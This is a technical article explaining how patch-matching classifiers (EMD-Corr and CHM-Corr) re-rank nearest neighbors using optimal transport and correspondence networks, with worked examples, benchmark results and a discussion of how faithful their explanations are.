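# Re-ranking nearest neighbors by matching image patches

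## Nearest-neighbor image classification and the idea of comparing patches

A nearest-neighbor image classifier labels a new picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labeled collection and copying the most common label among them. It usually measures similarity over the whole image. Some newer classifiers then compare the new picture with its best candidates region by region, reorder the candidates by how well the regions match, and display the matching regions as an explanation of the label.

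*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) begins with a photograph of an ibex, a wild mountain goat, against clouds and blue sky. A whole-image classifier labels it "parachute" because it finds the photograph most similar to scenes of parachutes against the same kind of sky. A patch-matching classifier labels it "ibex" because the regions it matches to training photographs lie mostly on the animal. Another example is a picture of a hen with a small printed pattern added, designed to make neural networks output "toaster". The pattern misleads whole-image comparison, while patch matching relies on the hen's head and neck. Nguyen and colleagues picked both pictures to illustrate their method, so the pictures show a kind of mistake that patch matching can correct, but not how often it does so.

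### From a picture to a list of numbers

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly because many pixels change when a goat moves a few steps to the left. Programs instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images. Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The 2022 classifiers use embeddings from ResNet-50, a 2016 network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

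The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Each cell, usually called a patch, lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Its 2,048 numbers, the patch embedding, also carry information from outside that square, because earlier stages of the network mix in the surroundings. Average pooling then takes the mean of the 49 patch embeddings, which leaves one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image. This makes images fast to compare, but the mean is the same whatever order the embeddings are in, so pooling discards the spatial structure, as Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching*.

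To compare the picture it has to classify, the query Q, with a training image G, the program takes their pooled embeddings f(Q) and f(G) and computes the cosine distance:

D(Q, G) = 1 − f(Q)·f(G) / (‖f(Q)‖ ‖f(G)‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' magnitudes. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have distance 0, and the distance grows as the directions diverge.

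The sky can dominate the comparison between two images because the dot product of two averages equals the average of all the dot products between their parts. So f(Q)·f(G) is a mean over every pairing of a query patch with a training patch, or 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the goat fills 4 cells of the query and a parachute fills 4 cells of the training image. Then 45 × 45 = 2,025 of the pairs, or 84%, compare sky with sky, and only 16 compare the goat with the parachute. The formula itself doesn't favor the goat, but patches with larger numbers in their embeddings count for more, so the real shares will differ, and a network that responds strongly to goats can still classify the image correctly.

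A kNN classifier (k nearest neighbors) sorts all the training images by their distance from the query, keeps the k closest, and outputs the most common label among them. Nguyen and colleagues tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 for k and chose 20. The share of neighbors with that label also serves as a confidence score, so if 12 of the 20 neighbors are ibexes, the confidence is 60%. The method has no final classification layer to train, and its owner can add or remove labeled images at any time.

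### Why the fine comparison comes second

Comparing patches takes far more computation than comparing pooled embeddings. ImageNet, the standard collection, has more than a million training images, and comparing 2,401 patch pairs for each would require nearly three billion comparisons per query, not counting the work of deciding which patches match. The two classifiers of 2022 therefore retrieve a shortlist of 50 images by whole-image distance, re-rank those 50 by their patches, and classify the query by a vote among the top 20. EMD-Corr matches patches by optimal transport, while CHM-Corr uses a network built to predict which places in two images correspond. Both score each candidate on only five patch pairs.

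The second stage is slow even with 50 candidates. When Nguyen and colleagues timed 1,000 ImageNet queries, an optimized search program found the neighbors in about 17 seconds, but re-ranking them on one graphics processor took 2,219 seconds with EMD-Corr and 10,643 seconds with CHM-Corr. At EMD-Corr's rate, matching one photograph against 1.2 million training images would take around 15 hours.

Comparing whole images first can improve accuracy as well as speed. In *DeepFace-EMD*, Phan and Nguyen (2021) tested a two-stage face recognition system against the patch comparison alone, run over their entire gallery of 13,233 photographs. The patch comparison alone took about 12 times as long (729 seconds against 61) and was less accurate. Evidently the whole-image embedding captures information that the patches miss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the coarse comparison removes the obviously dissimilar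 images so that the fine one can work on the hard cases, and that together they capture both the general meaning of a picture and its layout.

Re-ranking only selects which 20 of the 50 shortlisted candidates vote, so the classifier cannot predict a category that the first stage missed. The ibex photograph was classified correctly only because whole-image comparison had already retrieved some ibexes, though it ranked them too low.

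### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many systems show users similar training images that played no part in the classification. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had an ordinary network choose a label, then retrieved the three training images in that category nearest to the query. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the user saw three lorikeets. This kind of explanation is post-hoc, meaning it is produced after the decision, and removing the three images would not change the label. A kNN classifier, by contrast, uses its neighbors to choose the label. The 2022 paper claims that matched patches are also part of the decision, since they determine how the candidates are re-ranked and the new ranking determines the vote. It describes its classifiers as ones that first explain and then decide.

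In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives a well-known argument for preferring such models. The argument is that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Rudin prefers models that provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute.

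Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Attention weights, which show how heavily a language model draws on each word, had that reputation before experiments cast doubt on it. The paper also separates two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge is weighing a computed risk of reoffending. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

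Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

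Matched patches, such as two boxes around two pairs of horns, can look convincing to almost anyone even if they made no difference to the ranking. There is no settled test for whether they did. Most of the debate about faithfulness has concerned language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness in those models as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

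### The test images

Research on patch matching repeatedly uses the same few datasets. Four of them (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, DAmageNet and Adversarial Patch) provide shifted data, meaning test images that differ systematically from the training images.

| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | About 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from animals to household objects; a separate set of 50,000 validation photographs serves as the ordinary test |
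| ImageNet-ReaL | The same validation photographs with reassessed labels, often several to a picture |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artworks, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 categories |
| DAmageNet | The validation photographs with pixel changes computed to fool classifiers in general |
| Adversarial Patch | The validation photographs with a small round pattern that pushes ResNet-50 toward "toaster" |
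| CUB-200 | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, many of them hard for a layperson to tell apart |
| LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) | 13,233 photographs of faces; 1,680 people appear at least twice |

ImageNet's labels need some caution because each photograph has only one, even if it shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, and because a few categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are the same thing. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had several networks propose labels for the validation photographs and asked five people to judge each proposal. In the resulting ImageNet-ReaL, a prediction counts as correct if it is one of the accepted labels. ImageNet-R avoids part of the problem by leaving out some categories. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) explains that annotators would have struggled to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one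 of a Norfolk terrier. The smaller set of categories also made any misclassification a glaring one.

The repairs were incomplete. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators recheck the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also checked collections derived from ImageNet, looking at the labels of images on which two very different models agreed. They found at least 456 mislabeled images in ImageNet-R (roughly 1.5%) and 2,861 in ImageNet-Sketch (roughly 5.6%). Errors on this scale could account for some of the gap between two classifiers that differ by only a point or two.

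Nguyen and colleagues optimized the pattern in Adversarial Patch against ResNet-50. Their kNN and patch-matching classifiers use ResNet-50's embeddings but not its final layer, which turns the pooled embedding into a label. The attack therefore targeted the ordinary network directly and the other classifiers only through the embeddings they share with it.

### How the method came together

The mathematical part of patch comparison is older than modern neural networks. In 1989 Peleg, Werman and Rom compared two gray-scale images by treating brightness as piles of pebbles and finding the way to rearrange one image's pebbles into the other's with the least effort. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas applied the idea to image search in *A Metric for Distributions with Applications to Image Databases* (1998), and Rubner and colleagues gave the full account in 2000. They summarized each image by its main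 colors or textures, weighted by how much of the image each one covered. A desert landscape needs only a couple of entries, blue and yellow-brown, while a carnival in Rio needs many. They defined the distance between two images as the least total effort of moving the weight from one summary to the other, and named it the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), following a suggestion by Stolfi.

The use of matched patches as explanations developed separately. In *Patch Correspondences for Interpreting Pixel-level CNNs*, Fragoso, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied networks that output an image, such as a street scene colored by object type. They rebuilt both the input and the output from training patches with similar embeddings, so that a viewer could see which training images each part of the picture resembled. Different parts could match different training images. They called this "explanation-by-correspondence".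 To save time, they also searched only the training images nearest overall.

Later work applied EMD to patch embeddings instead of colors. *DeepEMD* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) used it for few-shot classification, where a program must recognize a category from one or a handful of examples. With so few examples, a cluttered background can push the whole-image embeddings of two pictures of the same thing far apart, so *DeepEMD* matched their parts instead. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues applied the same kind of matching to image search. They added the shortlist and stressed that the total similarity splits into contributions from pairs of parts, which a person can inspect. Later that year, Phan and Nguyen applied the method to faces behind masks and sunglasses.

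The 2022 classifiers applied the approach to ImageNet and compared only five pairs of patches instead of all 2,401, few enough to draw on a screen. They also dropped the whole-image distance, which Phan and Nguyen had kept, from the final score, so that a viewer could trace the re-ranking to particular patches. The researchers then showed the results to several hundred people, which nobody had yet done with explanations of this type. Anh Nguyen of Auburn University is an author of this paper, the face study and the 2021 study with the lorikeets, so much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. The conference version of the 2022 paper lists its authors in a different order, as Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen.

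Their paper makes three claims about matched patches, and each could be false even if the other two were true. The first is that the patches shown to the user determined the label. The second is that matching patches makes a classifier more accurate on shifted data, such as sketches, covered faces and photographs altered to fool the classifier. The third is that people who see the matched patches get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

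## Re-ranking by optimal transport

Whether matched patches determine a label depends on how the classifier turns them into a ranking. EMD-Corr, the 2022 classifier that uses optimal transport, works as follows:

1. It retrieves the 50 training images with the smallest whole-image cosine distance to the query.
2. For the query and each of the 50 candidates, it takes the 49 patch embeddings that ResNet-50 produces just before pooling.
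3. It gives every patch a weight, which sets how much the patch counts in the comparison.
4. It computes the cosine distance between each query patch and each candidate patch.
5. It finds the cheapest way to move the query's weight onto the candidate's patches, and keeps the five pairs of patches with the largest flows between them.
6. It scores each candidate on those five pairs, reorders the shortlist by score, and outputs the most common label among the top 20.

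The vote in the last step counts all 20 images equally, so moving a candidate from fifteenth place to first can change what the user sees but not the label.

### The transport problem

Let q₁ to q₄₉ be the query's patch embeddings and g₁ to g₄₉ the candidate's. Query patch i has weight uᵢ and candidate patch j has weight vⱼ, and each set of weights adds up to 1. Let dᵢⱼ be the cosine distance between qᵢ and gⱼ, calculated the same way as for whole images. The whole shortlist requires 120,050 of these distances.

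A transport plan is a table of flows, where fᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from query patch i to candidate patch j. The program looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

The plan has to satisfy three conditions:

- fᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair
- Σⱼ fᵢⱼ = uᵢ for every query patch i
- Σᵢ fᵢⱼ = vⱼ for every candidate patch j

Optimal transport treats each query patch as a pile of pebbles and each candidate patch as a hole of fixed size. All the pebbles must go into the holes, and every hole must be filled exactly. The Earth Mover's Distance is the least total work this takes, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

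The conditions on the row and column totals, known as marginal constraints, make this a comparison of whole images. The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues leaves them out and requires only that the flows be non-negative and add up to 1. As written, the program could put all the weight on the single closest pair of patches, so two photographs with one similar square of grass would count as near-identical. Zhao and colleagues give the full set of constraints, and the algorithm that both papers use enforces them.

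The column totals also stop many query patches from matching the same candidate patch. In *Semantic Correspondence as an Optimal Transport Problem*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe such many-to-one matches as a common failure of programs that look for corresponding points in two pictures. If each point is matched to its closest partner, dozens of points can end up matched to the same distinctive spot. They address this by maximizing the total agreement between the two images instead of choosing each match separately.

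### A three-patch example

Suppose each image has only three patches, showing a goat's head, its body and the sky. The query's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the candidate's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each cell below gives an invented distance and the flow in the optimal transport plan.

| | Candidate head (0.4) | Candidate body (0.4) | Candidate sky (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query head (0.5) | distance 0.1, flow 0.4 | distance 0.6, flow 0.1 | distance 0.9, flow 0 |
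| Query body (0.3) | distance 0.5, flow 0 | distance 0.2, flow 0.3 | distance 0.8, flow 0 |
| Query sky (0.2) | distance 0.9, flow 0 | distance 0.8, flow 0 | distance 0.1, flow 0.2 |

The query's head has more weight (0.5) than the candidate's head can take (0.4). The remaining 0.1 goes to the candidate's body, which has room for it because the query's body supplies only 0.3. The total cost is

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

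A third of that cost comes from the leftover 0.1, which moved a distance of 0.6. If every query patch could go to its closest partner, regardless of how much weight that partner can take, the cost would be only 0.13. The extra 0.05 arises because the two images divide their weight differently. Sending the leftover weight to the sky instead would push some of the query's sky onto the candidate's body and raise the cost to 0.28.

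### Sinkhorn iterations

A program can solve the transport problem exactly by linear programming, but EMD-Corr has to solve it 50 times for each query. It uses a faster approximation named after Richard Sinkhorn, who in 1967 published a paper on scaling a matrix to prescribed row and column sums. As Zhao and colleagues set it out, the approximation adds a term to the cost:

Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ (log fᵢⱼ − 1)

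The added term is lower when the plan spreads its weight over many pairs, which is to say when the plan has high entropy. The number λ sets how strongly the program favors spreading. This entropy regularization is useful because it gives the solution a simple form. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each flow has to balance one multiplier for the row constraint and one for the column constraint:

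dᵢⱼ + λ log fᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βⱼ

Solving for the flow gives

fᵢⱼ = aᵢ Kᵢⱼ bⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/λ), aᵢ = exp(αᵢ/λ) and bⱼ = exp(βⱼ/λ)

The program knows K from the distances. Instead of 2,401 flows, it has to find only 98 scaling factors, one for each patch in the two images. It starts with every bⱼ equal to 1 and alternates between two steps:

- Set aᵢ = uᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ bⱼ, which makes every row total correct.
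- Set bⱼ = vⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ aᵢ, which makes every column total correct but disturbs the rows.

Each round disturbs the totals less than the one before, and EMD-Corr runs 100 rounds.

The goat example shows why the algorithm needs more than a few rounds. With λ = 0.05, the value Zhao and colleagues use, the columns sum to 0.501, 0.299 and 0.200 after the first row step, instead of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The column step corrects this, but the rows then sum to 0.399, 0.401 and 0.200 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The flow from the query's head to the candidate's body should reach 0.1. It is still below 0.01 after ten rounds, but is within 0.001 of its target by the thirtieth.

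A larger λ speeds up convergence but spreads the flow across more patch pairs. In the extreme case, the distances have no effect on the plan, and each flow is the product of the two patch weights. The transport distance in the goat example would then be 0.50 instead of 0.18. With equal weights on all 49 patches in each image, it would be the average of all 2,401 patch distances, which is close to the whole-image comparison that patch matching is meant to improve on. So λ has to be small enough to keep the matches distinct.

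### Keeping five pairs

An exact solution for two sets of 49 patches needs at most 97 non-zero flows, and the Sinkhorn version makes all 2,401 flows at least slightly positive. Either is too many to draw. Nguyen and colleagues tried showing 9, 16 and 25 pairs and found the pictures too crowded to interpret, while three pairs gave users too little information. They settled on five, the usual number in displays of nearest neighbors. They wanted the pictures to be legible, but they also argue that using only a few pairs helps the classifier focus on distinctive regions, such as a bird's head.

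They then score each candidate on the same five pairs that the user sees. If L is the set of pairs with the largest flows, the appendix gives the score as

d_EMD = Σ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs in L

Despite its name, this quantity is no longer the Earth Mover's Distance. In the goat example, keeping only the two largest flows (0.4 and 0.3) gives 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, whereas the full distance is 0.18. The score now omits the leftover piece of the head, which had the highest transport cost in the plan.

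Counting only five flows lowers some candidates' scores by a larger share than others', which can change the ranking. A full plan always moves a total weight of 1, so its cost is an average distance. The five largest flows may carry much of that weight for one candidate and little for another. Suppose candidate A's five largest flows are 0.02 each, at a distance of 0.5, and candidate B's are 0.08 each, at a distance of 0.2. B's matches are closer and carry more weight, but the formula ranks A first, with a score of 0.05 against 0.08 for B.

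Other ways of scoring the same pairs reverse the order:

| Score over the five pairs | Candidate A | Candidate B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance × flow, lowest first | 0.05 | 0.08 | A |
| Flow alone, highest first | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Similarity × flow, highest first | 0.05 | 0.32 | B |
| Distance × flow, divided by total flow, lowest first | 0.50 | 0.20 | B |

Similarity here means 1 minus the distance. With a full plan, ranking by total distance or total similarity gives the same order, because the two totals always sum to 1 (0.18 and 0.82 in the goat example). After truncation, they sum to whatever flow remains, so the two rankings can disagree.

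The division in the last row of the table has a precedent in the original Earth Mover's Distance, which could compare images with unequal total weights, leaving part of the larger one unmatched. *Code for the Earth Movers Distance (EMD)*, the documentation for a C program that computes this distance, explains that the program divides by the smaller total for this reason. The five-pair formula has no such division.

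EMD-Corr may not rank images by the formula in the appendix. The paper's main text instead describes the score as a sum over the five flow weights. The instructions that Nguyen and colleagues published with their code show a function that takes the number of pairs, set to five, and returns a value called "emd_distance". The name suggests a distance, but the instructions don't define the calculation, so the program could be adding up either distances or similarities. Anyone who wants to reproduce the classifier, or to say how much each displayed pair contributed to a ranking, would need to check the function's code.

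### Weighting the patches

The weights are set before matching, and the flow between two patches cannot exceed the weight of either one. A pair can therefore have a large flow only if both patches have large weights.

The simplest scheme is uniform weighting, which gives each of N patches the same share:

uᵢ = vⱼ = 1/N

With equal weights, each patch in a 7 by 7 grid gets 1/49, or about 0.02. Zhao and colleagues criticize equal weighting because it makes background count as much as the object. It also causes trouble when one photograph shows a whole object and the other shows only part of it, since the rest of the object has nothing suitable to match.

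Their alternative, cross-correlation, weights a patch by its similarity to the other image as a whole. Let ḡ be the average of the candidate's patch embeddings. The weight of a query patch is then

cᵢ = qᵢ·ḡ / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖ḡ‖), uᵢ = max(0, cᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, cₖ)

The candidate's weights are computed the same way, using the average of the query's embeddings. The maximum sets negative similarities to 0, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. For example, if three patches have similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, their weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

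Average-pooling correlation, which comes from *DeepEMD*, uses the dot product without dividing by the magnitudes:

uᵢ ∝ max(0, qᵢ·ḡ)

A patch whose embedding has larger numbers therefore gets more weight, even if the embedding points in the same direction as another patch's. Phan and Nguyen instead distinguish the two schemes by what they compare each patch with. Cross-correlation uses the output of the network's last linear layer, and average-pooling correlation uses the pooled embedding. The 2022 paper uses the name cross-correlation but describes a cosine similarity with ResNet-50's pooled embedding, so its scheme combines features of both. Because the same name can refer to different calculations, comparing results across these papers requires checking the formula.

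Both correlation schemes adapt to the pair of images, so the same query patch can have a high weight against one candidate and a low weight against another. But neither scheme identifies which patches belong to the object. Cross-correlation favors what the two images have in common, which may be the background. If a candidate is mostly sky, for example, its average embedding will tend to resemble sky, and the query's sky patches will get high weights.

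Weighting remains a concern in newer systems. *Elvis* (Suma, Kordopatis-Zilos and Kalantidis, 2026) describes an image-similarity model that still includes an optimal transport step, with data-dependent adjustments that suppress uninformative local embeddings.

### Testing the two choices

Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of pairs and the weighting separately to test the effect of each. The table also includes the plain kNN classifier for comparison. The two rows for CUB-200, the bird photographs, use embeddings from different networks, one trained on iNaturalist (a large collection of wildlife photographs) and the other on ImageNet.

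| Accuracy (%) | kNN, no re-ranking | Five pairs, cross-correlation | All 2,401 pairs, cross-correlation | Five pairs, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.59 | 74.47 |
| CUB-200, iNaturalist embeddings | 85.46 | 84.98 | 85.42 | 79.72 |
| CUB-200, ImageNet embeddings | 54.72 | 60.29 | 59.44 | 53.47 |

Cutting 2,401 pairs to five changed accuracy only slightly. It rose by 0.34 points on ImageNet and fell by 0.44 points, or about 25 of the 5,794 test photographs, on birds with the iNaturalist embeddings. Whatever the program adds up, its five-pair score orders candidates about as well as the full distance does, so reversals like that of candidates A and B can't lower accuracy much overall on these images.

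Changing the weights mattered far more, at least for birds. With uniform weights, accuracy fell from 84.98% to 79.72%, so about 305 fewer photographs were classified correctly. This accuracy is well below that of the kNN classifier, which does no matching. Both versions used the same patch distances and transport algorithm, so telling species apart seems to depend more on deciding which patches count than on finding a partner for each patch.

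The experiment used uniform weights only with five pairs, so the drop may show that they are a bad way to choose five pairs, not that they are a bad way to compare two images. When all 49 patches in each image have equal weight, there is always an optimal exact plan that pairs them one to one, with a flow of 1/49 for every pair. All 49 flows are then tied, so the five largest are undefined. The entropy term breaks the tie in favor of patches with a single good partner, since a patch of sky with 20 equally good partners divides its flow among them. But a patch with a single good partner may be useless for identifying a bird. The five pairs would also carry at most 5/49 of the weight, about 10%.

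Earlier results from Zhao and colleagues support this reading. They kept all the pairs and included the whole-image similarity in the score. In that setup, replacing uniform weights with cross-correlation raised accuracy on birds by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Their task and embeddings were different, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between half a point and five points is large. Testing uniform weights with all 2,401 pairs on EMD-Corr would help separate the two explanations.

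Neither change had much effect on ImageNet, probably because re-ranking is less able to change the result there. ImageNet has more than a thousand training photographs per category, so a shortlist of 50 can come almost entirely from one category. If 41 or more of the candidates share a label, that label wins the vote regardless of their order. CUB-200 has only about 30 training photographs per species, so at least 20 or so of the 50 candidates must belong to the wrong species, and a poor ordering can bring them into the top 20.

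### Training the matching and mixing in the whole image

EMD-Corr adds matching to an already trained network, whereas *DeepEMD*, the method it builds on, trains the network end to end. During training, *DeepEMD* predicts the category from the transport cost and uses prediction errors to adjust the embeddings. The network can therefore learn patch embeddings for which images of the same category have a low transport cost. This approach suits few-shot classification, which has too few examples to need a shortlist. EMD-Corr uses ResNet-50, which learned embeddings to be averaged and passed to a final layer, and that training did not require individual patches to match well.

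Structural matching, the 2021 method of Zhao and colleagues, can be used during training, because every Sinkhorn step is differentiable, but it can also run on a finished network. Training with it gave mixed results. With Margin, a standard training method, precision rose from 65.16% to 65.36% on birds but fell from 76.65% to 75.61% on cars. With Multi-Similarity, another standard method, precision improved on all three test collections, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Most of the benefit came from matching at test time, which is the only stage at which EMD-Corr uses matching.

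The 2021 method measures the similarity of two images as

s_struct = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two patches. It usually shrinks the 7 by 7 grid to 4 by 4, which leaves 256 pairs, and sums over all of them. It then adds the whole-image cosine similarity and ranks the top 100 candidates by the total.

Zhao and colleagues introduced these parts one at a time. They tested on categories that the network had not seen in training and measured how often the top-ranked image belonged to the query's category. Besides birds, they used photographs of 196 kinds of car and of 22,634 products sold online. These are the results with Margin training:

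| Precision of the top result (%) | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image similarity only | 62.47 | 72.18 | 78.39 |
| Patch matching only, uniform weights | 63.64 | 74.86 | 77.30 |
| Patch matching with shortlist and whole-image similarity | 64.96 | 76.02 | 78.53 |
| The same with cross-correlation weights | 65.16 | 76.62 | 79.26 |

Patch matching alone did worse than whole-image similarity on products. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the marginal constraints, which require the transport plan to match every part of one picture to some part of the other. Sellers photograph the same product from very different angles, so this requirement forces bad matches. Restoring whole-image similarity and the shortlist recovered the loss and added more than a point on birds and cars.

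The method improved precision even with a coarse grid and a short shortlist. According to the supplement by Zhao and colleagues, a 2 by 2 grid raised precision on birds from 62.47% to 64.15%, and the full 7 by 7 grid raised it to 65.58%. Re-ranking ten candidates gave the same precision for the top result as re-ranking 500.

Despite that evidence for mixing, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the whole-image distance to keep the ranking traceable to particular patches. A mixed score can obscure the reason for a ranking. For example, Phan and Nguyen's face system ranks by 0.7 times the patch distance plus 0.3 times the whole-image distance. Suppose one candidate has a patch distance of 0.18 and a whole-image distance of 0.40, and another has 0.20 and 0.30. Their mixed scores are 0.246 and 0.230, so the second candidate ranks higher although its patches match less well. A user looking at the boxes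 could not tell why the worse match ranked first.

Dropping the mixture removes that problem from the final score, but EMD-Corr still uses whole-image information. It uses the pooled embeddings to choose the 50 candidates and to set the cross-correlation weights, which largely determine which five pairs the program keeps.

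## Re-ranking by dense correspondence and keypoint matching

CHM-Corr, the other 2022 classifier, finds its matches before it measures any patch similarity. EMD-Corr uses one set of patch distances both to choose its pairs and to cost them. CHM-Corr takes its pairs from a separate network that predicts which places in two photographs correspond. It works as follows:

1. It retrieves the same shortlist of 50 training images as EMD-Corr.
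2. It places a point at the center of each of the query's 49 patches.
3. For each candidate, a Convolutional Hough Matching (CHM) network predicts where those 49 points lie in the candidate, and the program rounds each prediction to a cell of the candidate's 7 by 7 grid.
4. It scores the query's patches by cross-correlation, the measure behind EMD-Corr's patch weights, and discards those below a threshold of 0.55.
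5. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining query patch and its match, using ResNet-50 embeddings.
6. It averages the five highest similarities, reorders the shortlist by that average, and takes the same vote as EMD-Corr.

### How the network finds corresponding points

*Convolutional Hough Matching Networks* (Min and Cho, 2021) presents a network designed to match different objects of the same kind, such as two dogs in different poses. The network is named after the Hough transform, an old technique for finding a shape in an image, in which each visible part votes for the position of the whole.

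The network passes both images, resized to 240 by 240 pixels, through most of ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. This gives a 15 by 15 grid of embeddings for each image. It then resizes each grid to three scales, so that a goat that fills one photograph can match a smaller goat in another. Let F(x) be the embedding at location and scale x in the first image, and F′(x′) the embedding at x′ in the second. The network computes

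c(x, x′) = max(0, F(x)·F′(x′) / (‖F(x)‖ ‖F′(x′)‖))

for every combination. The result is the correlation tensor, which has 675 × 675 = 455,625 entries.

Nguyen and colleagues write in their appendix that these embeddings come from several layers of ResNet-101, but the design they cite takes them from a single layer at three scales. The longer journal version, *Convolutional Hough Matching Networks for Robust and Efficient Visual Correspondence* (2021), adds a second layer.

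A single entry of the tensor is unreliable, because an eye can resemble a dark pebble. The network therefore replaces each entry with a weighted sum over the pairs around it:

c_HM(x, x′) = b + Σₚ Σₚ′ c(p, p′) k(p − x, p′ − x′)

Here p runs over the neighbors of x and p′ over those of x′, k gives the voting weights, and b is a constant. If two places really correspond, the places around them should correspond too.

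Suppose the goat's eye in the query has a similarity of 0.6 with the candidate's eye and 0.7 with a pebble. The horn above the query's eye has a similarity of 0.8 with the patch above the candidate's eye, but only 0.1 with the patch above the pebble. The muzzle below the query's eye has similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 with the patches below the candidate's eye and the pebble, respectively. If the pair itself has weight 1 and each neighboring pair has weight 0.5, the true match scores 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 1.35. The pebble now scores lower, at 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.85.

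The voting window covers 5 by 5 locations and three scales in each image, so 75 × 75 = 5,625 pairs contribute to each entry. Min and Cho let the network learn the weights, but they make pairs share a weight if they have the same distance from p to x, from p′ to x′, and between p and p′ when one window is laid over the other. This leaves 220 weights to learn. After training, the largest weights belonged to pairs close to the center with nearly the same position in both windows, much as in the goat example.

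Earlier versions of Hough matching pooled all votes across the whole image, so a background patch could gain support just by having the same displacement as the object. On a hard benchmark of hand-marked points, the network placed 46.3% of points correctly with local voting, 38.2% with global voting, and 21.6% with no voting.

After the first vote, the network keeps the best-scoring scale for each pair of locations, enlarges both grids to 30 by 30, and votes again on position alone. It then converts the scores into coordinates. For query location i, it turns the scores of the 900 candidate locations into probabilities wᵢⱼ, favoring the area around the highest score, and takes the weighted average position:

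predicted position of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × position of j

A point between grid locations gets a blend of the predictions around it. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network returns a position for every point, even those on parts that the second photograph doesn't show.

### One network matches and another scores

CHM-Corr uses two networks trained for different tasks. The matching network was trained to locate corresponding points in PF-PASCAL, a set of about 1,300 pairs of photographs in which people had marked those points. ResNet-50, which scores the matches, was trained to sort photographs into categories. The networks also receive different crops of the same photograph, one 240 by 240 pixels and the other 224 by 224, so their grids line up only approximately.

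Using separate networks to match and score patches filters out some errors. If the matching network places the query's horns on a rock, ResNet-50 will probably give the pair a low similarity, and it will drop out of the top five. But ResNet-50 can't then find the real horns elsewhere in the candidate. Viewers see only pairs that the matching network proposed and ResNet-50 rated highly, and if a pair looks odd, they can't tell from the boxes which network is responsible.

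The score is simpler than EMD-Corr's. The main text of the 2022 paper describes a sum over the five pairs and the appendix describes an average, but both give the same ranking. Each pair adds only its own similarity, so a reader can see how much it contributed.

The demonstration code, which Hugging Face hosts as *added CHM classification*, ranks candidates by an average that counts discarded patches as zeros instead of leaving them out. If only three of the five query patches pass the threshold against a candidate, and each scores 0.9, the average is 0.54, so that candidate ranks below one with five matches at 0.6. The ranking also allows any number of query patches to match the same cell of a candidate, so all five displayed pairs could end at one cell.

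The threshold had little effect on accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values from 0.2 to 0.8 on 5,000 ImageNet images, and accuracy stayed between 73.78% and 74.52%, a difference of 37 images. The plain kNN classifier reached 74.62% on the same images. They did not repeat the test on birds, where the choice of weights had made a large difference to EMD-Corr.

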